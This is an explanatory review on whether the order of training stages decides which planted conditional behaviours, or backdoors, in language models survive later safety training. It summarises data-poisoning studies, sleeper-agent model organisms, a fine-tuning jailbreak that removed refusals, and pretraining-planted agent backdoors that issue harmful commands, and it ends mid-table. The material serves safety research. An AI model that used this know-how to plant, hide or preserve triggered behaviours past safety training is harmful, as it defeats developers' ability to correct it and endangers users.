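# Does the order of fine-tuning stages decide which trained-in behaviours survive safety training?

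## The training stages, the three places to insert a behaviour, and how survival is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train these models in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so later training can change anything the model learned earlier.

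Some of what a model learns shows only under a particular condition. For example, a model might answer in English unless the prompt contains one odd phrase, in which case it answers in German. If its developers keep training it on data where the phrase never occurs, the German may disappear, persist, or vanish from every test and come back when someone trains the model on something else. The outcome may depend on whether the model picked up the habit before, during or after the training that turned it into an assistant. This matters most when the habit is harmful, because it affects whether developers can trust safety training to remove what the model learned earlier.

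### What each stage changes

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes training as a list of phases. Each phase pairs a dataset $D_i$ with an objective $J_i$ and starts from the weights the previous phase produced. In this notation, asking about order means asking what happens when two phases in the list are swapped.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model trains on a vast body of text, and the objective is to raise the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it:

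$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Late pretraining, or midtraining, usually keeps the same training objective and strengthens particular skills by adding code, mathematics and instruction-like text to the general data mixture. Liu and colleagues point out that "midtraining" has no standard definition.

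Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the form of an answer, by training the model to imitate examples. The formula hardly changes. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the sum now runs only over the tokens of the response $y$, given the prompt $x$:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can therefore only directly strengthen behaviour that appears in those attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this limit in a model learning to use a search tool. Before any SFT, every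 query the model wrote was malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts succeeded and RL could strengthen them. The same limit applies to unwanted behaviour. If no prompt in the RL stage contains the odd phrase, the German answers are never scored, and the reward cannot act on them directly.

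SFT, DPO and RL, in whatever combination a developer uses, make up assistant tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The stages are very unequal in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and settings for every stage of an open family of models, and the figures for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version look like this:

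| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | 3.4 billion tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 260,000 answer pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL | about 172,000 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate scales each adjustment to the weights. It falls by a factor of 300 from the top of the table to the bottom.

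Safety training, meaning later training intended to make the model honest and harmless, has no row because Olmo 3 has no such stage. Ettinger and colleagues mixed safety prompts into the other stages. In the Think version of the model, which reasons at length before answering, these make up about 4% of the SFT prompts and 6% of the DPO prompts. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, also put safety data inside SFT, and then ran RL before DPO, the reverse of the Olmo order. Their 8-billion-parameter model went through one more stage, which trained it towards a published charter of principles. A separate final round of safety training is therefore mostly a feature of experiments. The start of assistant tuning is also hard to pin down. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so a behaviour inserted "before assistant tuning"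 might still come after a fair amount of it.

A later training stage can also make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints, which are saved states of the model from different points in training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The Instruct model's rate was 3.0% after SFT. DPO raised it and RL partly reversed the increase, leaving the finished model at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% in the finished model. The stages differ in data as well as method, so these increases can't be attributed to DPO itself. Still, safe behaviour weakened during ordinary later training that was not designed to weaken it.

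### A behaviour with a switch

A conditional behaviour is something a model does only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a phrase or a circumstance. Many conditional behaviours are ordinary features. Apertus 1.5, for example, is meant to write out its reasoning before answering only when a flag in the prompt is set. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that somebody put in on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use the word only for malicious cases, as writers on security tend to. The wider sense is more useful for studying survival because it also covers benign backdoors, such as the helpful ones that *Backdoor4Good* (2026) attempts to build.

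The French and English models in *Gaperon* (2025) carry a harmless backdoor. Their developers scattered 25,600 passages through the pretraining data, each of which starts in English and switches to German after a three-word Latin trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces one of them, a blurb for a fantasy novel that changes language mid-sentence. Each passage appeared only once in training, but on 1,000 new documents containing the trigger, the 1.5-billion-parameter model switched to German 89.6% of the time, the 8-billion model 98.3% and the 24-billion model 99.0%.

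Those percentages are triggered rates, the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears. Papers on attacks call this the attack success rate. A triggered rate alone can't establish that a model has a backdoor, because a model that always writes German would score 100% without one. Souly and colleagues, who studied a similar English-to-German switch, therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger and when it had a near miss, a phrase that resembles the trigger.

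The Gaperon rates show that the models learned the switch. They are weaker evidence about whether it lasts, because the German passages appeared throughout pretraining and the models had always seen some of them recently.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad behaviour so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. The best-known example is the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, which reported conditional behaviours that survived safety training. Souly and colleagues say that these behaviours were more likely to persist in larger models and were not inserted during pretraining. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes, and Souly and colleagues call the findings on persistence through realistic safety training inconclusive. An obvious possible explanation for the differing results is the stage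 of training at which the behaviour was inserted.

### Three places to put it

Insertion is the training that teaches the conditional behaviour. Relative to assistant tuning it can go in three places:

| Arrangement | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | insertion | assistant tuning | safety training |
| After | assistant tuning | insertion | safety training |
| Together | assistant tuning with the insertion examples mixed in | (nothing) | safety training |

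Each of the three insertion points has a counterpart outside the laboratory. A behaviour can be inserted before assistant tuning through pretraining data, which comes largely from the public web, where anyone can plant text. It can be inserted during assistant tuning through tainted examples in the fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors. It can be inserted afterwards by someone who downloads a finished assistant and trains it further.

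The table also shows that a behaviour inserted before assistant tuning has to survive two later stages, while in the other two arrangements it has to survive one. This difference is easy to forget when reading results.

"Before" covers a range from passages spread over trillions of tokens of pretraining to a brief extra round of training on a finished base model. A fair comparison of these points needs separate models. Planting an early and a late trigger in one model and seeing which fades first would take less compute, but the two triggers would not be independent trials. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model with some triggers from pretraining and others from continued pretraining, and finds that training away one backdoor can also weaken a backdoor from a different stage.

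### Measuring what survives

Let $r_0$ be the triggered rate at the start of a later training stage and $r_1$ the rate at its end. Erosion is the drop $r_0 - r_1$, in percentage points. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) defines persistence, or how much of the behaviour remains, as the ratio $r_1 / r_0$.

Take two invented models that both finish safety training with a triggered rate of 40%. Model A began at 100%, model B at 60%.

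| | Start | End | Erosion | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 40% | 60 points | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 67% |

Safety training took three times as many points off behaviour A as off behaviour B, although both end at 40% in the final column of the results table. That column alone therefore doesn't show how durable each behaviour is.

We can't conclude that B is sturdier either. Suppose B's developers inserted the behaviour before assistant tuning, which then reduced the triggered rate from 100% to 60%. Persistence multiplies across stages, so B's total is 0.6 × 0.67, or 40%, the same as A's. The 0.67 alone leaves out the loss during assistant tuning. A result on order is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the triggered rate after every stage, starting with insertion.

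Even models that start with the same triggered rate can be hard to compare, because the rate cannot go above 100% and two models at that ceiling may have learned the behaviour to very different depths. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model the German switch with three different mixtures of planted and clean data. They waited until the triggered rate was close to 100% in each case, then continued training on clean text only for at least 1,700 further steps. The three rates fell along different paths, and two of the curves crossed. The one that dropped faster at first was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking depended on when the measurement stopped. With only three mixtures to compare, they decline to say what caused the differences.

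Small test sets also add noise. A rate of 40% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which is enough to hide a modest effect of order or create a false one.

A triggered rate of zero can mean either removal, where the behaviour is gone from the model, or suppression, where it no longer appears but can return with a little further training. Training the model a little more on data that does not teach the behaviour, then testing the trigger again, can help distinguish the two. If the German comes back, the earlier stage had only suppressed it. If it does not, removal becomes more likely, though another kind of further training might still bring it out.

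Partial outcomes are also common. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether training a second, harmless backdoor into a model would displace the first. Across the 100 pairs in which the second backdoor took hold, about 56% of the originals were erased. The other 44% were still detectable, with some intact, some weakened and some rerouted. Neither the type of trigger nor the choice between training all the weights and training a small added set predicted the outcome. The outcomes were classified by how the models behaved in tests, so some of the backdoors counted as erased may only have been suppressed.

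### What else moves when the order moves

Changing where a behaviour is inserted nearly always also changes the number of examples, the amount of training that follows, the learning rate and the model that is trained on the behaviour.

The number of planted examples is the easiest thing to get wrong when comparing stages. Souly and colleagues found that, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, how well a model learns a backdoor depends mainly on the absolute number of planted examples and very little on their share of the data. Making planted text 1% of the data at each stage would therefore make the comparison unfair. At Olmo 3's sizes, 1% of the SFT data is 34 million tokens, while 1% of the pretraining data is 59 billion, about 1,700 times as many.

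The stages also differ in learning rate, which at the peak of Olmo 3's pretraining is nearly four times that of SFT. The rate in later stages affects how much of the inserted behaviour they can overwrite. The starting model matters too, because a base model has far fewer settled habits about how to answer a request than an assistant does. The same thousand examples may work with those habits or against them, so the triggered rate may differ before any survival test begins.

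Time since insertion is hard to control. An experimenter can equalise the examples and the learning rate, but an earlier insertion always has more training after it. The best available remedy is to give the late-inserted model an equal amount of extra training on unrelated data before safety training starts. If the early behaviour still lasts longer or fades faster than the late one, recency alone is a poor explanation. This control is imperfect because training on unrelated data may weaken a behaviour at a different rate from assistant tuning.

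## How later training weakens earlier learning, and when order changes the result

All of a network's skills share the same weights, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another. This damage is called interference, and a large loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. We can calculate the damage from a single training step and, with slightly more work, how much the order of training matters.

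### What one training step does to an earlier behaviour

Let $L_B(\theta)$ be the loss on the conditional behaviour, meaning how badly a model with weights $\theta$ performs it on prompts that contain the trigger. Let $L_S(\theta)$ be the loss on the safety data. The gradient $g_S$ lists the slopes of $L_S$, one for each weight, and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A training step of size $\eta$, the learning rate, moves the weights the opposite way:

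$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_S$$

For a small step, any other loss changes by its own slope times the movement. The behaviour's loss therefore changes by

$$L_B(\theta') - L_B(\theta) \approx g_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, g_B \cdot g_S$$

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and safety training improves the behaviour. If they are opposed, the product is negative, the loss on the behaviour rises, and the model forgets it. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the step does not change the behaviour.

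Safety data that never contain the trigger can still produce gradients that oppose the triggered behaviour, because triggered and ordinary prompts pass through many of the same weights. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the effect of sharing outputs in small image classifiers that learned to tell one pair of categories apart and then another. When each pair of handwritten digits had its own two outputs, learning a new pair lowered accuracy on the old one by 1.3 points on average, compared with 35 points when all the pairs shared the same two outputs. A language model picks every token from one vocabulary, so its tasks always share outputs, and any separation between a triggered behaviour and the others has to come from further inside the network.

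The first-order formula misses something when the model has learned the behaviour thoroughly. No small change to the weights then improves the behaviour, so $g_B$ is close to zero and the inner product vanishes whatever the safety data contain. The damage comes from the next term in the expansion:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_S^{\top} H_B\, g_S$$

$H_B$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_B$, which describes how each slope changes as each weight changes. At a minimum of $L_B$, the curvature term can only be zero or positive, so it never helps the behaviour. Kwapong estimated how much of the damage came from slope and how much from curvature after 20 steps on a new task. Slope accounted for 25–35% of the damage in networks that had learned the old task well and forgot it slowly, and 57% in a network that had only partly learned it, at 78% accuracy. How thoroughly a model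 learned a behaviour therefore affects how later training damages it, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between models that are similar only in their triggered rates.

### What swapping two steps changes

Now let $A$ stand for assistant tuning, with its own gradient $g_A$ and Hessian $H_A$, and take one step on $A$ followed by one step on $B$. The second step uses the behaviour's gradient at the new weights, which is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two possible orders end at

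$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta g_B - \eta g_A + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels everything except the curvature terms:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

$H_B g_A$ measures how much a step of assistant tuning changes the update that insertion then makes, and $H_A g_B$ measures how much a step of insertion changes the update that assistant tuning then makes. Order matters to the extent that the two differ.

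Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. In *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, Dherin (2023) derived it for continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. He found that when the network learns the tasks together, the corresponding measure of conflict is the inner product of their gradients.

The bracket gives the difference in weights between the two orders. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, shows that the loss on any target task differs between the orders by about $\eta^2$ times the inner product of that task's gradient with the bracket. The sign of this inner product predicts which order is better for the target. Sweeney tested the prediction on language models by running both orders. With a single step on each dataset, the prediction was correct 98.1% of the time for SFT and 98.9% for DPO. With 20 steps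 on each, it was correct 73.1% and 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. Real fine-tuning stages run for far longer, so although the formula explains where order effects come from, it can't forecast the result of swapping two whole stages.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, reached a similar conclusion on nine language models of 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added weights instead of the full model. When they computed the formula and ran the two orders on the same batches of data, measurement and prediction agreed almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. But the step size at which order began to matter varied about a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks.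 A bracket estimated on one sample of data also failed to predict the effects on the tasks when tested on other samples.

They also point out that the derivation assumes an optimiser that doesn't use past gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of them, so each gradient continues to affect the weights for some steps. This can make the difference due to training order proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, and therefore much larger when $\eta$ is small.

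Across Kwapong's image tasks, the amount a network forgot about an old task almost exactly matched the gap in performance on that task between the two training orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this is close to true by construction. A network that learns a task last finishes near its best on that task, so the gap is simply the damage that later training does to a network that learned it first. A fair test of inserting a behaviour early or late therefore needs to put both models through a further training stage, because comparing them as soon as assistant tuning and insertion are both finished only measures forgetting.

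### An example with two weights

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model simple enough to follow by hand. Its output is the inner product of an input $x$ with the weights $w$, and every stage trains until it fits its data exactly. Many settings of the weights may fit, and gradient descent ends at the one nearest to where the stage began. If a stage has a single example with target $y$, and $x$ has length 1, the whole stage reduces to one update:

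$$w_{\text{new}} = w + (y - x \cdot w)\,x$$

The stage finds its error on the example and moves along the input just far enough to remove it.

Suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0). The behaviour is to output 1 on the input (1, 0). The assistant task is to output 0 on the input (0.5, 0.866). The two inputs are 60 degrees apart, so what the model learns about one partly carries over to the other.

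Suppose insertion comes before assistant tuning. The output on (1, 0) is 0 and should be 1, so insertion moves the weights to (1, 0). The output on the assistant input is now 0.5 and should be 0, so assistant tuning adds −0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) to the weights, giving (0.75, −0.433). The behaviour's output, which equals the first weight, has fallen from 1 to 0.75.

If assistant tuning comes first, it changes nothing, because weights of zero already output 0. Insertion then moves the weights to (1, 0), and the behaviour's output is 1. Training on both examples together requires weights that fit both, so the first weight must be 1 and the second must satisfy 0.5 + 0.866$w_2$ = 0, which gives −0.577. The behaviour's output is again 1.

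If a safety stage then repeats the assistant example, only the model with late insertion changes. It outputs 0.5 on that example, so the safety stage corrects it in the same way that assistant tuning corrected the model with early insertion. The model with early insertion and the jointly trained model already output 0, so they stay the same.

| Insertion | Weights before safety stage | Behaviour's output | Weights after safety stage | Behaviour's output |
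|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.75, −0.433) | 0.75 | (0.75, −0.433) | 0.75 |
| After | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.75, −0.433) | 0.75 |
| Together | (1, −0.577) | 1 | (1, −0.577) | 1 |

During the safety stage, a behaviour trained before assistant tuning keeps all of its remaining strength, while one trained after it loses a quarter. The two models still finish with identical weights, because assistant tuning had already removed from the early behaviour what the safety stage would otherwise have removed. Only joint training changes the final result. It optimises the weights for the behaviour and the assistant task together, which leaves the safety stage with no error to correct.

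The order formula accounts for the gap between the first two rows before the safety stage. If the loss is half the squared error, then at the starting weights $g_A$ is zero and $g_B$ is (−1, 0), so the bracket comes to (0.25, 0.433). With a step size of 1, this equals the difference between (1, 0) and (0.75, −0.433). The formula is exact here because the slopes of a squared error change at a constant rate.

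Early and late insertion tie only if every stage runs to completion. Suppose assistant tuning and the safety stage each remove only half of the error they start with. The late behaviour then ends at 0.875 and the early one at 0.8125, because the early one has been partly corrected twice and the late one only once. Real stages stop well short of an exact fit, so the late behaviour can survive better just because it was trained in more recently.

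The example also leaves the trigger out of the safety data. If the safety stage instead trained the model to output 0 on (1, 0), the behaviour would fall to 0 in all three arrangements, so order would no longer affect it.

A more serious omission is that the inputs never change. In a real network, the angle that matters is between the internal representations of the prompts, which training alters. Assistant tuning might move the representations of triggered and ordinary prompts closer together or further apart before insertion begins. Early training can also shape the features that later stages work with. According to one theory of specialised features, this is the main reason early exposure matters.

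### Similar tasks and long sequences

How much the two-weight model forgets depends on the angle between the inputs. Assistant tuning leaves an early behaviour intact at 90 degrees, halves its output at 45 degrees, and reduces it to 0.03 at 10 degrees.

For two tasks that a model learns once each, Evron and colleagues prove that there is no forgetting at 0 or 90 degrees and the most at intermediate angles. This is compatible with the previous paragraph because their theorem assumes that a single set of weights of limited size can perform every task, which rules out nearly identical inputs with very different targets. A conditional behaviour can require such inputs, since the trigger may be all that separates two prompts with different targets. By this reasoning, a behaviour should last longest when the model represents its trigger very differently from anything in the later training data.

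The order of training stages matters less the more often each kind of data returns. When the two-weight model repeats insertion and assistant tuning in the same order, the behaviour's output after assistant tuning rises from 0.75 in the first round to 0.9375 in the second and 0.984 in the third, as the weights approach the joint solution. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero when training cycles repeatedly through a fixed set of compatible tasks. This is the reasoning behind replay, which mixes earlier data into a later training stage.

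With more than two tasks, some orders are much better than others. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) derives a linear network's average final error from the similarities between its tasks and the order in which it learns them. In one calculation, five tasks formed a chain, with A most similar to B, B to C, and so on. The order A, B, C, D, E was among the worst. The best orders, such as A, E, C, D, B, had about one seventh of the error of the worst.

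According to the theory, the least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last, and neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. Experiments on small image classifiers supported both rules. Earlier work also favoured placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (Bell and Lawrence, 2022) found that order significantly affected results, and that placing dissimilar tasks side by side worked better than a smooth progression, which Bell and Lawrence had expected to do best. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for linear models, the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early on.

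Evron and colleagues' analysis suggests why it helps to train on dissimilar tasks one after another. Each stage moves the weights to the nearest point that fits its own task, which also brings them closer to a solution for all the tasks. If the next task is very similar, the weights barely move and remain far from that shared solution.

An order that follows these rules may still fail to preserve a conditional behaviour. The rules would put such a behaviour at the start of the sequence, because it is about as untypical as a task can be. But they minimise the average error over all the tasks, and an order can do that while leaving a large error on the least typical one. Li and Hiratani's theory also assumes that the network trains on each task once, to completion, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

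### Forgotten or hidden

Much of what appears to be forgetting in language models is temporary, although the mathematics so far equates a rise in loss with lost learning.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They took copies of the model saved at different points in this training, retrained them on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. The two halves covered different facts, so the retraining could not have taught the copies the answers they were tested on. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end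 of training, which shows that the model had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer questions.

The gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions during those first steps, as expected from the first-order formula. Zheng and colleagues also found that the early updates changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question-answering training had, so training on the new task began by undoing the format learned from the old one.

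The same pattern has been reported in safety training. A Llama 2 chat model refused every request in a set of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. After further fine-tuning on ten refusals, it refused about 99% of them. A behaviour can therefore disappear and reappear too quickly for the underlying knowledge to have been destroyed and rebuilt.

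In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain one way later training can weaken earlier learning, and show that a model can recover old facts without retraining on them. They trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on new facts that paired invented people with real companies, cities, countries and languages. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly.

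They trace the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. At first, training reduces the error on the new facts fastest by moving every internal representation towards the region where the new answers lie. The representations of the old facts move too, so the model stops producing those facts, but their positions relative to one another hardly change. Later, the model has to distinguish between the people in the new facts. The shared shift interferes with this, and training reverses it. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating.

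The old facts do not always recover. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, the shared push remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. Palit and colleagues then removed the single strongest direction from each matrix of weight changes, and most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

These experiments concern facts rather than triggered behaviours, but they suggest a hypothesis about safety training. If most answers in the safety data are alike, as refusals are, the training may push all of a model's responses in a common direction. It could then reduce the rate of a triggered behaviour to zero while leaving most of what the model learned during insertion in place. In smaller transformers trained on invented biographies, Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the collapse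 deeper. Two safety stages with different learning rates might therefore differ more in how thoroughly they hide a behaviour than in how much of it they erase.

In an earlier study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) taught small transformers to count one letter in a string, fine-tuned them to count another, and then looked for the original ability inside the network. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability in some of the models. They call the change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper", a thin layer over a capability that remains underneath. Larger learning rates altered more of the original computation.

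They ran a similar test on small models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Within 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the stories contained a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method. A model whose pretraining had never included twists reached 31% in the same number of steps. By 3,000 steps the difference had largely gone, so the models differed in how fast they learned to write twists.

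Jain and colleagues did not test whether behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove than behaviours from fine-tuning, because they never taught the same capability at both stages with the same number of examples. That difference is a natural inference from the idea that pretraining builds deep capabilities and fine-tuning adds thin wrappers.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) comes closer, with an experiment on a much larger model. The experiment used two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. One version had learned the philosophy through SFT alone, and the other through midtraining on documents about it, followed by SFT. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on ordinary questions unrelated to the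 philosophy. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, and the midtrained version had lost 39%.

This fits the idea that earlier learning lasts longer, but the midtrained model was also trained on much more material about the subject, which could explain the result equally well. The behaviour had no trigger, and each version went through the later training only once.

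The same study shows the effect of timing more clearly. The SFT data that taught the philosophy had also lowered the model's score on a test of scientific knowledge. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to repair this using ordinary questions paired with Qwen's own answers. Mixing these in from the start recovered most of the score and kept the behaviour, whereas adding them afterwards recovered the score but weakened the behaviour. In the two-weight model, too, joint training finds weights that serve both purposes, while a later stage lets them drift away from whatever is no longer trained.

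### Strong and weak path dependence

These results bear on the broader question of whether neural network training is path dependent, meaning that the same data can lead to different models, or to models that respond differently to more training, depending on the route taken. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hubinger and Hebbar, 2022) describes what to expect if this dependence is very strong or very weak. Its intended readers worry about AI systems acquiring bad goals during training and want to know whether checking or correcting a model early does any good.

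If training is maximally path dependent, the circuits (groups of weights that carry out a particular computation) that a network forms early are never deleted outright, and later training builds on them. High-level properties stay roughly constant through the last phases of training. A behaviour inserted before assistant tuning could become part of what later training builds on, while the same examples given to a finished assistant would have to fit around behaviours it had already learned. Testing a model halfway through training would reveal a lot about the finished model. But small details of training would also change the outcome, so two runs with the same order of stages might give different results, and comparing two orders using one run of each would provide only weak evidence.

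With minimum path dependence, training often replaces older circuits with better ones, and the order in which they formed doesn't affect the result. Inserting a behaviour early or late should then produce the same model, given enough further training. Any difference after a short safety stage would shrink if the stage were extended, and repeated runs would give the same result.

The two-weight example shows how both cases can arise from the same data. Every setting of the weights along a line fits the safety example exactly, and the behaviour's output can take any value along that line. If training stops at the nearest fit, the final weights depend partly on where it began, which is why the jointly trained model ends somewhere different from the other two. Developers commonly add weight decay, a slight, constant pull towards smaller weights. Given enough time, it moves all three models along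 the line to (0, 0), where the behaviour is gone and the earlier training no longer affects the result. Path dependence in this example therefore depends on how long the last stage runs and what else acts on the weights during it.

Hubinger and Hebbar mostly take no position on which case describes real networks. Hubinger had already treated the two cases separately in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), because he thought there wasn't enough evidence to choose between them. Readers of the joint post offered evidence on both sides. One pointed to work on "ossification", in which pretraining can leave a model less able to adapt to new data. Another noted that induction heads, circuits that help a model continue a repeated pattern, form at around the same point in training in models of different sizes, which suggests that the path training takes matters little. A third argued that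 the answer probably depends on the training process, and one of the post's authors agreed.

Jain and colleagues' experiments on hidden capabilities complicate the predictions. The early circuits survived fine-tuning, which looks like strong path dependence, but the behaviour they produced had largely stopped. Safety training could likewise suppress a conditional behaviour while leaving its circuits intact. The survival of early circuits therefore implies only that a behaviour will be easy to bring back, not that it will persist. To test persistence and ease of recovery separately, an experimenter would have to lengthen the safety stage to see whether the gap between early and late insertion closes, then retrain both models briefly to see in which one the behaviour returns faster.

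## Behaviours planted before assistant tuning

Researchers can test early insertion directly only by planting a behaviour during pretraining and then training the same model into an assistant. Pretraining is expensive, so the few experiments that do this use models far smaller than commercial ones. The results depend heavily on which behaviour was planted.

### Four behaviours and one training recipe

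Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs they replaced 0.1% of the text with randomly placed chats that taught one of four behaviours. They then applied SFT and DPO, using helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests.

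| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a hand-written extraction request |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

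Without the trigger, the planted models produced no more gibberish than clean models. The behaviour also survived when the planted text made up a much smaller share of the training text, down to 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it had any measurable effect after assistant tuning, compared with a clean model. This is a looser standard than the ratio $r_1 / r_0$, which they could not have calculated because the planted behaviours were ways of replying in a conversation, and base models do not reliably hold conversations. For the base models, they give only sample outputs. The study therefore measures how much of each behaviour remained after assistant tuning, but not how much the tuning removed.

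### Why the harmful answers disappeared

One explanation is that the safety data directly opposed this behaviour. The harmful requests in the planted chats came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between answers, and so did the safe answers used in SFT and DPO. Assistant tuning therefore taught the model to refuse much the same kind of request that was answered in the planted chats.

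That explanation can't be complete. Assistant tuning also taught the model to answer ordinary questions sensibly, which opposes gibberish just as directly, yet the gibberish survived.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their family, were not capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the models' replies differed sharply from a clean model's and were often nonsense. A safety classifier may well pass nonsense as harmless, which would explain why the safety score stayed level despite the trigger's effect.

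This behaviour is also difficult to plant early. As Souly and colleagues point out, a base model normally continues harmful text with more harmful text, so the trigger has no refusal to override until assistant tuning creates one. The trigger would therefore do little to help the model predict the harmful answer during pretraining, and the model might learn only a weak link between the two. A switch to German or gibberish is different because only the trigger predicts it. If this is right, early insertion works best for behaviours that are unusual even for a base model. Without the rate of harmful answers before SFT, the experiment can't show whether the harmful behaviour was overwritten or never properly learned.

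### A behaviour that emerges during assistant tuning

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), measured the triggered rate after every stage. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% planted text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by writing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue one particular harmful command when the trigger appeared. The table gives their highest set of results, averaged over three runs, as the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

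| Model size | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | RL |
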